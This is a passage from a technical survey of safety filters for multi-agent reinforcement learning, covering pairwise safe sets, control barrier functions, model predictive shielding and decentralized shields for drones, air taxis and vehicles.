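| All three | The rear car stops at 90 m, and the middle car must stop by 92 m | At most 2 m |

Each pair is safe on its own, but the group cannot avoid a collision because there is room for only one of the two cars to stop behind the truck.

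A joint policy that keeps the team safe also keeps every pair safe. The team's maximal safe set therefore lies inside the intersection of the pairwise safe sets. It can be smaller than the intersection, because different pairs may need the same agent to do different things. Reachability researchers call the gap between the two sets the *leaky corner*. According to Choi and colleagues, nobody knows how to identify it without repeating the whole calculation for all the constraints together.

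An example with three air taxis illustrates the problem. Taxi 1 flies at 110 knots. Taxi 2, about 1.3 km away, approaches diagonally at the same speed, and taxi 3, about 1.4 km away, comes from the opposite direction at 60 knots. The taxis can't stop in the air, and at 110 knots their tightest turn has a radius of about 570 m. Every pair starts inside its pairwise safe set. Taxis 1 and 2 avoid each other when only those two are flying, but with all three in the air, they come closer than the safety distance, although each is trying to avoid the others.

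Choi and colleagues attribute this to a start in the leaky corner. The simulation alone doesn't prove that, because it rules out only one joint policy and they didn't compute the safe set for three taxis. But the example proves that pairwise safety combined with pairwise avoidance is not enough to keep the group safe.

*Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) uses "leaky corner" for a different situation, a safe state in which the pairwise safety conditions leave an agent no permitted action even though a different controller could still keep the agents apart. No controller can do that in a leaky corner as Choi and colleagues define it.

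Combining pairwise sets thus certifies too much, whereas Li and Azizan's search certifies too little. Certifying too much is usually the more harmful error.

The pairwise sets can still help such a search. If even one pair can't avoid a collision when both agents cooperate, the whole team is doomed, provided that other agents can't influence how the two move. A team could therefore use the safety search to certify some states as safe and the pairwise sets to rule out others as doomed. Only the states in neither group would remain ambiguous.

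### A filter built on the pairwise value

For two agents i and j, let D be the smallest distance that will ever separate them if both do their best to stay apart. If d is the safety distance, the pair is safe exactly when D ≥ d. The difference B = D − d is an undiscounted safety value, so it still measures the safety margin when the pair is inside the safe set.

Choi and colleagues turn B into a control barrier function by limiting how fast it may fall:

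dB/dt ≥ −κB,

where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 0.1 per second, B may fall by at most 20 m per second when it is 200 m, and by at most 5 m per second when it is 50 m. At B = 0 it may not fall at all, so a pair that starts in its safe set stays there. They call this combination a *control barrier-value function*.

The safety filter takes the actions ûᵢ and ûⱼ that the learned policies propose and looks for the nearest pair of actions that satisfies the condition. It minimises

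‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖² + ‖uⱼ − ûⱼ‖²

subject to the limit on dB/dt. If the proposed actions already satisfy the limit, the filter leaves them alone. Otherwise it shares the correction between the two agents. Both solve the same problem and carry out their own part of the answer, so each has to know what the other proposes to do.

With three agents, agent 1 must satisfy one condition for agent 2 and another for agent 3. There may be no action that satisfies both, even if each can be satisfied on its own. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) notes that such conflicts become more likely as the number of agents grows, and proposes a scheme that allocates responsibility for avoiding collisions. The paper on missile systems instead lets the filter relax some conditions for a penalty, so that it strictly enforces the condition for a fast-approaching neighbour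 and relaxes the one for a distant neighbour. The filter then always produces an action, but that action may be unsafe.

### Needing help from at most one neighbour

D applies only when both agents cooperate. If the other agent might do anything, agent i needs a second value, D_worst, which is the smallest distance it can guarantee when the other agent behaves as badly as possible. D_worst is never larger than D. For the two oncoming cars 90 m apart, D is 10 m but D_worst is 0.

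Choi and colleagues use the two values to describe states in which agent i's constraints don't conflict. They require that

- D ≥ d for every neighbour that agent i can observe, and
- D_worst < d for at most one of these neighbours.

Agent i may then need the cooperation of one neighbour, and the two can avoid each other because D ≥ d. All the other neighbours can keep clear of agent i whatever it does, so agent i can concentrate on that one neighbour.

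This proof has a small gap. It relies on the distant neighbours keeping away from agent i, whereas D_worst measures whether agent i can keep away from them. The two can differ, for instance when one aircraft is faster than the other. For identical vehicles, a condition based on distance alone closes the gap if it covers every combination of speeds and headings.

Such a condition is also easier to use. Choi and colleagues define one using the *conflict radius*, the smallest distance beyond which D_worst ≥ d always holds. They give a conflict radius of 4,600 ft (about 1.4 km) for air taxis with a safety distance of 2,200 ft, and 1.0 m for small drones with a safety distance of 0.5 m. An agent then only has to ensure that no more than one neighbour is inside its conflict radius and that D ≥ d for each neighbour.

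Both figures look too small for the definition. The drones can fly at 1 m/s and brake at 0.5 m/s², so two that meet head-on at top speed need 2 m between them to stop, even if both brake. From 1.1 m apart, they would pass within about 0.2 m of each other even if they braked and swerved at once. A radius of 1.0 m does fit two drones that both brake from their nominal speed of 0.5 m/s, since each stops in 0.25 m, leaving 0.5 m between them. Likewise, two air taxis that meet head-on at 110 knots and both turn away must start almost exactly 4,600 ft apart to keep 2,200 ft between them. The published radii therefore seem to be based on cooperation at nominal speed rather than the worst case.

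Even with a correct radius, the condition for agent i accounts only for agent i's own close neighbours. Suppose agents A, B and C fly in a row, with A and C each close to B but far from each other. A has only one close neighbour, so its condition holds. But B has two, and if it swerves to avoid C, it may not do what A needs to stay safe.

The condition doesn't guarantee the group's safety, even if it holds for every agent. An agent with no close neighbours may still have to keep clear of several others at once, and the manoeuvre that avoids one may bring it closer to another. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the other agents' avoidance manoeuvres can interfere with one another. Ruling this out would require checking a combinatorial number of interactions, which they describe as an open problem.

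### Learning to stay out of crowds

Since they can't guarantee safety once several agents meet, Choi and colleagues train agents to make such meetings rarer. Their method, Layered Safe MARL, has three layers:

1. A learned policy steers each agent toward its waypoints while avoiding crowded encounters.
2. A prioritisation module picks the neighbour with the smallest B, the one with which a violation is most urgent.
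3. The pairwise filter corrects the agent's action with respect to that neighbour only.

The policy receives a penalty when two or more neighbours are inside the conflict radius. The penalty grows with how far inside they are and how fast they are approaching. A single close neighbour brings no penalty, because the filter can deal with it. The policy receives no direct penalty for violating the constraint.

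The training procedure keeps the filter and the penalty off for the first half of training so that the agents can learn the task freely. It then switches them on and gradually raises the safety distance from zero to its final value. Agents trained with the full filter from the start tend to become too cautious.

The row of three agents shows a weakness in the second layer. A's most urgent neighbour may be B, while B's is C. A's filter then assumes that B will help, but B is responding to C instead. The first layer is supposed to prevent this, but how well it does depends on how well the policy has learned to.

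### Experiments with drones and air taxis

In the first set of drone simulations, Choi and colleagues compared nine ways of training the policy, using 100 random episodes per scenario. They used the filter in every test, and no drone violated the safety distance unless it started too close to another. The training methods therefore differed mainly in efficiency.

In the hardest scenario, six drones had to merge into a corridor and pass three waypoints each. Drones trained without safety measures reached 2.11 waypoints on average, and several neighbours were inside the conflict radius in 21.9 percent of the recorded instances. With the full method, the drones reached 2.42 waypoints and that share fell to 15.1 percent. Penalising every intervention by the filter reduced the share to 6.9 percent, but the drones then reached only 1.74 waypoints. In a smaller scenario with three drones, training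 with the filter but without the crowding penalty was slightly faster than the full method.

A second comparison included DGPPO (a learned method described below) and a standard filter with a hand-designed barrier function. Training used four drones for all three methods. The table shows the share of recorded trajectory data in which drones were too close, over 25 episodes per test.

| Test | DGPPO | Hand-designed barrier | Layered Safe MARL |
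|---|---|---|---|
| Four drones, random positions | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight drones, starts and goals in two lines | 9.1% | 8.8% | 0% |

Choi and colleagues write that their method "guarantees 100% safety" here, but 25 safe episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11 percent per episode. Their method also has an advantage over DGPPO because it uses a model of the drones' dynamics.

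They then flew three real drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing places. The flight took 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter but flown with it. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint while others were passing, and that drone had to come round again. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the flights didn't test the drones' own sensors.

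The air-taxi simulations are a harder test because the vehicles can't stop. Choi and colleagues modelled rush-hour traffic around San Francisco with a safety distance of 1,500 ft. In one scenario, eight taxis merge into a single corridor, and in the other, sixteen fly along two crossing corridors. Each result covers 25 episodes.

| Scenario | Training | Mean travel time | Too close | Several neighbours inside the conflict radius |
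|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No safety measures | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter, no crowding penalty | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Full method | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No safety measures | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter, no crowding penalty | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Full method | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method was fastest in both scenarios, and adding the crowding penalty at least halved the share of data in which taxis were too close. But violations remained, and in the crossing scenario the full method's share was almost the same as that of training without safety measures. If the records cover only the trips, the full method compares somewhat better, because its trips were a third shorter and taxis spent about a third less time too close per trip.

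These results support the idea that learning to avoid crowds helps where pairwise filters are weak. They don't show how often the remaining violations began in a true leaky corner. Some may have begun in safe states where the filters failed to coordinate. Telling these cases apart would require the maximal safe set, which nobody can compute with up to sixteen vehicles.

### Barrier functions for a whole neighbourhood

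Another approach is to learn one barrier function that takes all of an agent's neighbours into account at once. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) call this a *graph control barrier function* in *GCBF+*. The graph connects each agent to the agents and obstacles within its sensing radius. A neural network assigns each neighbour a weight that fades to zero at the edge of that radius, so the function doesn't jump when a neighbour arrives or leaves. The same network works for any number of agents.

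Each agent's barrier condition depends on the actions of all its neighbours, and one joint policy must satisfy all agents' conditions at once. A barrier function that is valid in this sense can't certify a leaky corner, because no joint policy could meet all the conditions there. The GCBF+ paper proves that such a function keeps a team of any size safe.

The proof doesn't cover the trained network, which has met the proof's conditions on sampled states at most. GCBF+ labels a training state as safe if the current policy avoids collisions from that state for a limited time. The method trained with 8 agents and ran with more than 1,000. Its success rate was above 95 percent in crowded two-dimensional scenes but only above 55 percent in complex scenes with realistic drone dynamics. Garg and colleagues, including some of the GCBF+ researchers, describe learned certificates as safe in theory but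 not in practice.

GCBF+ needs a model of the dynamics and an existing controller that can do the task. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same group, introduces DGPPO, which needs neither. DGPPO learns the undiscounted safety value of its current policy. The paper proves that, for any fixed deterministic policy, this value is a discrete-time barrier function. If the value is exact, the states it certifies form that policy's identified safe set.

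DGPPO then updates the policy to improve task performance where the barrier condition holds and to reduce the violation where it fails. It has to run each policy twice, once with random exploration to learn the task and once without it to learn the safety value. This doubles the simulation, but in an ablation, using the random runs for both purposes made the agents less safe and worse at the task.

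In the main tests, three agents performed seven tasks, such as covering goals or pushing a box, in three simulators. With the same settings throughout, DGPPO kept close to 100 percent of agents safe and had the lowest task cost among methods that did so. Zhang and colleagues also trained it with 8 agents and tested it with up to 512 at the same density. The share of agents that stayed safe for a whole run was 100 percent with 8 agents, 99.2 percent with 16 and between 98.2 and 98.7 percent with 32 to 512. The rate of 98.5 percent at 512 agents means about eight unsafe agents per run.

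The paper also proves that a valid barrier function remains valid for larger teams, but only if it is valid for as many agents as can fit into a circle of more than twice the sensing radius. At the sizes used in the experiments, several hundred agents fit. Training used 8 agents, far too few to check that condition, so the results with 512 agents are evidence of good generalisation but are not guaranteed by the theorem.

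The density of agents matters more for safety than their number. Zhang and colleagues say that DGPPO can't be used at much higher densities than it trained on. This limit may help explain its violations in the test by Choi and colleagues, where eight drones had to cross between two lines. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise found that DGPPO and other learned methods became unsafe as the number of agents on a fixed-size map grew.

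Adding a barrier function to a learned policy doesn't ensure safety by itself. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as achieving "zero-violation" safety but reports a violation rate of 3.3 percent. MACPO, which limits only average cost, had a rate of 2.3 percent in the same test, although it covered fewer goals.

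Guo and colleagues replace the learned barrier with a fixed controller that enforces distance constraints between each agent and its nearest neighbours. A learned policy chooses intermediate goals to prevent gridlock. In one task, this planning raised the share of agents that reached their goals safely from 49 to 87 percent. Between 98.6 and 99.9 percent of agents stayed safe across six tasks, and the method remained safe with up to 21 agents after training with three. But the method's safety theorem applies only if every agent can always satisfy all its constraints at once, and this condition fails in a leaky corner.

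## Checking a backup manoeuvre at run time

Pairwise guarantees fail for a group when different pairs need the same agent to do different things. A team can avoid this by fixing one joint backup policy in advance, such as every vehicle braking to a stop, and simulating it for all vehicles together before each action. In the earlier example of two cars behind a broken-down truck, both cars end the simulation at the 90 m mark, which reveals the collision that the three pairwise checks missed. The simulation starts only from the team's current state, so the team doesn't need a grid or a learned safety value.

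### Simulate first, then act

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced this kind of check for a single agent. It relies on a set of stable states, in which the backup policy can keep the system safe for ever, for example by standing still. Each time step has three parts:

1. Simulate the task policy's proposed action for one step.
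2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a stable state without a violation, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

Suppose the braking car chooses an action once per second and its task policy proposes to hold 20 m/s. At 70 m from the wall, the car would have 50 m left after one second and need 40 m to stop, so the check passes. At 55 m, it would have only 35 m left, so the check fails and the car brakes. One second later, it is travelling at 15 m/s with 37.5 m left. If the task policy now proposes to hold 15 m/s, the car would have 22.5 m left after another second, exactly the distance it needs to stop, so the check passes and the car stops braking.

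The system stays safe by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable, meaning that the backup policy leads safely from it to a stable state. If the check passes, the simulation has shown that the next state is recoverable too. If the check fails, the system takes the first step of the backup trajectory, and the rest of that trajectory still leads safely to a stable state. The next state is therefore recoverable in both cases, and the same argument applies to each later step. This assumes that the model is correct.

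The induction holds only if the first state is recoverable, and Bastani assumes that every run starts in a stable one. From any other state, there may be no working backup trajectory to continue. The shield can still pass an action that happens to lead to a recoverable state. Plank robots that turn together for a reward could get past the post this way, because the simulation tests the joint action they propose. But if the task policy proposes no such action, the shield applies a backup policy that ends in a violation. For example, if the car is too close to an obstacle to stop, it brakes and hits the obstacle even when it could have steered into a free lane.

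Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that moves to the right while balancing a pole. The learned policy kept the pole within its limits in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but almost never in runs of 1,000 steps. With the shield, the pole stayed within its limits at both lengths, although in the shorter runs the cart didn't travel as far as it did without the shield.

### Braking only some of the robots

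If designers treat a team as one large agent, a single failed check makes every robot brake. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) instead lets some robots follow their learned policies while others switch to their backup policies. N robots have 2^N such combinations, or 16 for four robots and more than a million for twenty. Ideally, the team would use the combination that keeps the most robots on their learned policies and still leads to a recoverable state.

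MAMPS (multi-agent model predictive shielding) searches for a good combination without trying them all. It calls a state recoverable for robot i if robot i reaches a stable state without a violation when all the robots follow their backup policies. The search works as follows:

1. Simulate one step in which every robot follows its learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, simulate all the backup policies and note the robots for which the state isn't recoverable.
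3. If there are none, carry out the actions. Otherwise, switch those robots to their backup policies for the first step and simulate again.
4. If a round finds only robots that have already switched, switch the whole team.

The search has to repeat because braking one robot can endanger another. Each new round has more robots on their backup policies than the last, so N robots need at most N + 1 rounds.

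Suppose cars A, B and C are driving in a row at 20 m/s. A is 50 m from a wall, B is 15 m behind A, and C is 50 m behind B. If all three drive on for one second and then brake, A hits the wall, so A switches to its backup manoeuvre and brakes now. If B brakes a second later, it travels 20 m farther than A and hits it, so B brakes now too. C can still drive on for a second, because that uses only 20 m of its 50 m gap. Treating the team as one agent would have made C brake as well.

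If the current state is recoverable, switching the whole team to the backup manoeuvre is always safe, so the search finds a safe combination and the induction still holds. However, the search can brake more robots than necessary. Suppose two cars are driving toward each other at 20 m/s, 110 m apart. If both drive on for a second, they'll be 70 m apart and need 80 m to stop, so both fail the check and both brake. Braking only one during that second would be enough, because the two cars would then need 100 m in total to stop.

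Zhang and colleagues tested MAMPS with three or four simulated robots and three or four obstacles, over 500 episodes per setting. Without a shield, fewer than half of the robots stayed safe for a whole episode in the hardest setting, even though training had penalised collisions. With either MAMPS or a shield that brakes the whole team, every robot stayed safe in every episode. MAMPS often reached goals about ten times as frequently as the other shield. With three robots, it reached goals almost as frequently as the unshielded policy, but with four it reached them much less frequently, probably because the robots met and braked more often.

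### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Model predictive shielding replaces a rejected action with full braking. A filter based on a control barrier function makes the smallest correction that satisfies its condition, but it can reach a state where no available action does. In discrete time, a common condition is

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ) · h(xₜ),

where λ is between 0 and 1. The margin may then shrink by at most the fraction λ per step.

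Let λ be 0.1, let a step last 0.1 s, and let h be the car's distance to the wall. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m per step, so the condition doesn't require any braking until the wall is 20 m away, but the car needs 40 m to stop. When the wall is 18 m away, the condition allows the car to move only 1.8 m closer in the next step. Even under full braking the car moves almost 2 m, so the filter has no solution and its guarantee is lost.

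The missing property is *recursive feasibility*, a guarantee that the filter will find a permitted action at every later step. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, obtain it by looking ahead until every vehicle has stopped. In their backup policy, each vehicle brakes fully while steering along the centre of its lane. At the speed limit of 50 km/h in their tests, the prediction covers at most 26 steps of 0.1 s. For each constraint, let B(x) be the smallest margin along this prediction. Their filter, the *Backup-Horizon control barrier function*, requires

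B(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(xₜ).

If all the vehicles brake now, the next prediction is the remainder of the current one, so its smallest margin can't be lower. Joint braking therefore satisfies the condition for every constraint at once, provided that each B starts at 0 or more. This means that constraints from several neighbours can no longer leave a vehicle without a permitted action. With λ = 1, the condition is the same as in model predictive shielding, but the filter moves a rejected action to a nearby permitted one instead of braking fully.

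### Letting each vehicle compute alone

The condition for a pair depends on both vehicles' actions, so a filter that checks it directly has to solve one joint problem for all vehicles. Letting each vehicle use half of the permitted decrease while assuming that the other follows its backup prediction can fail, because both vehicles may deviate from their predictions at once. Over a step of finite length, the combined effect on the distance between two turning rectangles can be worse than the sum of the separate effects.

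Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring both deviations along a direction fixed in advance. For each future step, this direction is the line along which the two backup predictions place the vehicles farthest apart. Suppose the smallest predicted gap is 6 m and λ is 0.5. Ignoring the required 10 cm clearance, at least 3 m must remain, so the vehicles may together close the gap by 3 m. If one vehicle's share is two thirds, it may come 2 m closer along this line and the other 1 m. Movements along the same line add up, so at least 3 m remains whatever each vehicle does within its limit.

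The larger share goes to the vehicle that has the other one farther ahead of it, such as the rear car in a queue. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, so both can calculate the same line and shares without exchanging their intended actions. However, the filter rejects some safe combinations of actions, in which one vehicle uses more than its share while the other uses less.

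The guarantee covers only the sampled instants and has three conditions. The vehicles must move as the model predicts. There must be a working joint backup in the first state and in the state after any new vehicle arrives. All vehicles must also cooperate and communicate reliably without delay. If two vehicles worked from different data, they could assign themselves shares that add up to more than the available gap.

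### Tests in simulated traffic

Xu and colleagues ran ten deliberately unsafe policies on a simulated roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12. They tested each filter in 60 one-minute runs. In the table, a run "loses its guarantee" if the joint backup would violate a required clearance at some step.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lose the guarantee | Switches to the backup per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
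|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup filter with a fixed horizon and half split | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon, one central filter | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Backup-Horizon, separate filters | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step at which the filter had no solution. A one-step filter still had collisions with exact vehicle shapes, while a backup filter had none even with approximate shapes. Switching to full braking less often made little difference to traffic flow, which was only about 2 percent lower with model predictive shielding. The clearest advantage of separate filters over the central one is computing time. With 20 or more vehicles, the central filter took longer than the 0.1 s available, while each separate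 filter took at most 8 ms on average, even with 50 vehicles.

The next test used recorded traffic from a roundabout in Aachen, Germany. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 human-driven cars and vans, which had covered 115 km, with simulated vehicles that entered at the same times and followed the same routes. The policies had trained on this roundabout with the filter running. None of the vehicles collided, and the median travel time fell by 14 percent, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds.

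About 90 percent of the time saved came before the vehicles merged into the ring. Only 2.0 percent of them stopped before entering, compared with 13.8 percent of the human-driven vehicles. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so a vehicle could enter even if a circulating vehicle had to brake. Vehicles typically entered if the next circulating vehicle was more than 1.4 seconds away, while human drivers wanted 3.9 seconds. The humans also had to guess where the others were going, so the comparison measures the benefit of shared routes and different priority rules as well as the filter. The ride was much less comfortable, with about four times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The vehicles drove 115 km without a collision, but that distance is too short to rule out a rate of one collision every 40 km, so the evidence for safety is mainly the proof.

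### Shields computed in advance

If a problem has a small finite model, a computer can work out the permitted actions before training. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses either a central shield that monitors the team's joint action or several shields that each cover part of the joint state space. The shield comes from solving a game in which the environment tries to force a violation and the team tries to prevent one. The solution gives all the safe joint actions in each state, but the agents have to communicate to choose one.

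Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn a central shield into a separate list of permitted actions for each agent. Every combination of actions from the lists must be safe. Their algorithm starts with one safe joint action, then goes through the agents in turn, adding an action to an agent's list only if it is safe with every combination of actions already on the other agents' lists.

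In the example of the two goods lifts, which share a limit of 4 units of power, the algorithm rules out most of the safe joint actions. Suppose it starts with both lifts drawing nothing and considers lift 1 first. Lift 1 may then draw anything from 0 to 4, so lift 2 must draw 0. Only five of the 15 safe joint actions remain, and the best reward falls from 12 to 4. If lift 2 goes first, five also remain, but the team can still earn 12. Melcer and colleagues describe the agent with priority as having "right of way". The shares in the Backup-Horizon filter likewise give each vehicle limits that don't depend on the other's choice, but the vehicles recalculate them at every step.

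Some tasks leave agents no freedom to choose actions independently. For example, if an even number of agents must choose a certain action, no agent can change its choice alone, so without communication the shield has to prescribe one joint action in advance. Each agent must also be able to track the shield's internal state without seeing what the others do. This can fail if, for example, agents control separate valves and water doesn't always flow when a valve is open, because an agent that sees no water can't tell whether another agent's valve is closed.

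The separate shields prevented all violations in the tests, and the agents earned about as much reward as with a central shield. A poster by Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including one in which the agents had momentum. Training without a shield caused thousands of collisions.

The problem becomes harder when agents see different things. Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The team is safe if agent 2 always does the same thing and agent 1 adapts. If an algorithm fixes agent 1's action instead, agent 2 can't know what to do. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, use a logic solver to search for safe assignments of actions. The general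 problem is undecidable, so their algorithm sometimes reports failure although a suitable shield may exist. Li and Azizan's search can likewise fail when a safe joint policy exists.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

A central filter for 20 agents has to check 190 pairs of agents and needs every agent's proposed action as input. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses such a filter only during training and deploys the policies without it. The filter is a one-step barrier filter rather than a backup simulation.

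Switching the filter off after training is unsafe. In a simulation with three robots and four obstacles, a standard learner then had collisions in 98 percent of episodes. During training, the filter had corrected unsafe proposals, and the learner had attributed the good results of the corrected actions to the original proposals. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the policy never learned how to handle them.

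Gadipudi and colleagues address the first problem by learning only from the actions that the robots carried out. This change alone reduced the rate to 8 percent. To address the second problem, they generate artificial states in which robots are close to obstacles or one another and moving closer. They calculate what the filter would do in each state and train the policy to imitate it, without running these states in the simulator. With both changes, no episode in this setting had a collision.

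They also prove a limit on how far imitation errors can take a robot past the safety boundary when it can set its velocity directly. The filter's condition lets a margin h shrink at a rate of at most αh. If the policy exceeds this rate by at most ν, the margin never falls below −ν/α, however long the run lasts. At −ν/α, the condition requires the margin to grow at rate ν, which cancels the error. With α = 1 per second and ν = 0.05 m/s, the robot crosses the boundary by at most 5 cm, so a buffer of 10 cm prevents a collision.

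Training, however, measures the average error rather than the largest. The proof bounds the probability of a collision by assuming that no kind of situation is much more common in use than among the artificial states used in training. For robots that control their acceleration, errors from the finite time step can use up most of the buffer, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests instead.

Policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes, a third of which had just one robot. Policies trained with three robots also had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With 20 robots at random positions, 3.3 percent of episodes had a collision. The policy took 0.6 ms per robot at every team size, whereas the joint filter took 16.9 ms for 20 robots. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

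There is still a trade-off between reward and safety. In a test with 16 robots, policies trained only to imitate the filter collided in 2 percent of episodes, while those that also learned from reward collided in 7 percent but reached more goals. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with their filter running reduced the collision rate, measured with the filter off, from 0.89 to 0.04 per km. There were no collisions when the filter stayed on.

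### Agents that cannot stop or do not cooperate

The Backup-Horizon proof requires every vehicle to come to a standstill. Air taxis that can't hover would need another stable state, such as flying in circles. With the turning radius of 570 m from the earlier example, the centres of two taxis' circles must be about 1.6 km apart to guarantee a separation of 1,500 ft. In dense traffic, few states would pass such a check, and the taxis can't circle forever because their fuel or battery charge is limited. Bastani's method allows stable states other than stopping, such as a quadcopter hovering or a robot standing upright. If small disturbances could topple the robot, a controller has to stabilise it, and the designer must verify the region where the controller works.

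Agents that don't cooperate undermine the check more directly. In the earlier example, the two oncoming cars 90 m apart pass the check, but they crash if only one driver brakes. Assuming the worst about the other driver doesn't help, because even a parked car isn't safe from someone determined to hit it. Designers therefore have to assume some limit on what others will do. Xu and colleagues tested only periods of traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, replaced every human driver, and left mixed traffic to future work. The shields by Melcer and colleagues also depend on every agent following its list.

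### Making more of a weak backup

Braking may be the wrong manoeuvre even when all agents cooperate. Without the truck, the two cars in the earlier example are in a safe state, because the front car can drive on while the rear car brakes. A joint braking check still rejects this state, since both cars would stop at the 90 m mark.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner to choose what a single agent does when its proposed action fails the check. The agent can then steer around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. On 13 tasks, the trained agents triggered the shield 76 percent less often and earned 29 percent more reward than with ordinary model predictive shielding. But every planned step must lead to a state from which the original backup policy works, so the planner doesn't enlarge the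 set of recoverable states.

A method called gatekeeper can certify more states. It simulates following the task policy for different lengths of time before switching to the backup policy, and uses the longest time that passes the check. The car with a free lane beside it fails the check if it must brake after one step, but passes with a later switch to braking if its task policy is already steering into that lane.

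Kim and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulated hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through and the robot could shelter in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal, whereas with gatekeeper it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then reached the goal. In a team, gatekeeper's longer simulation would have to predict how every agent acts under its learned policy as well as its backup, so each agent would need to know the others' policies or leave the check to a central computer.
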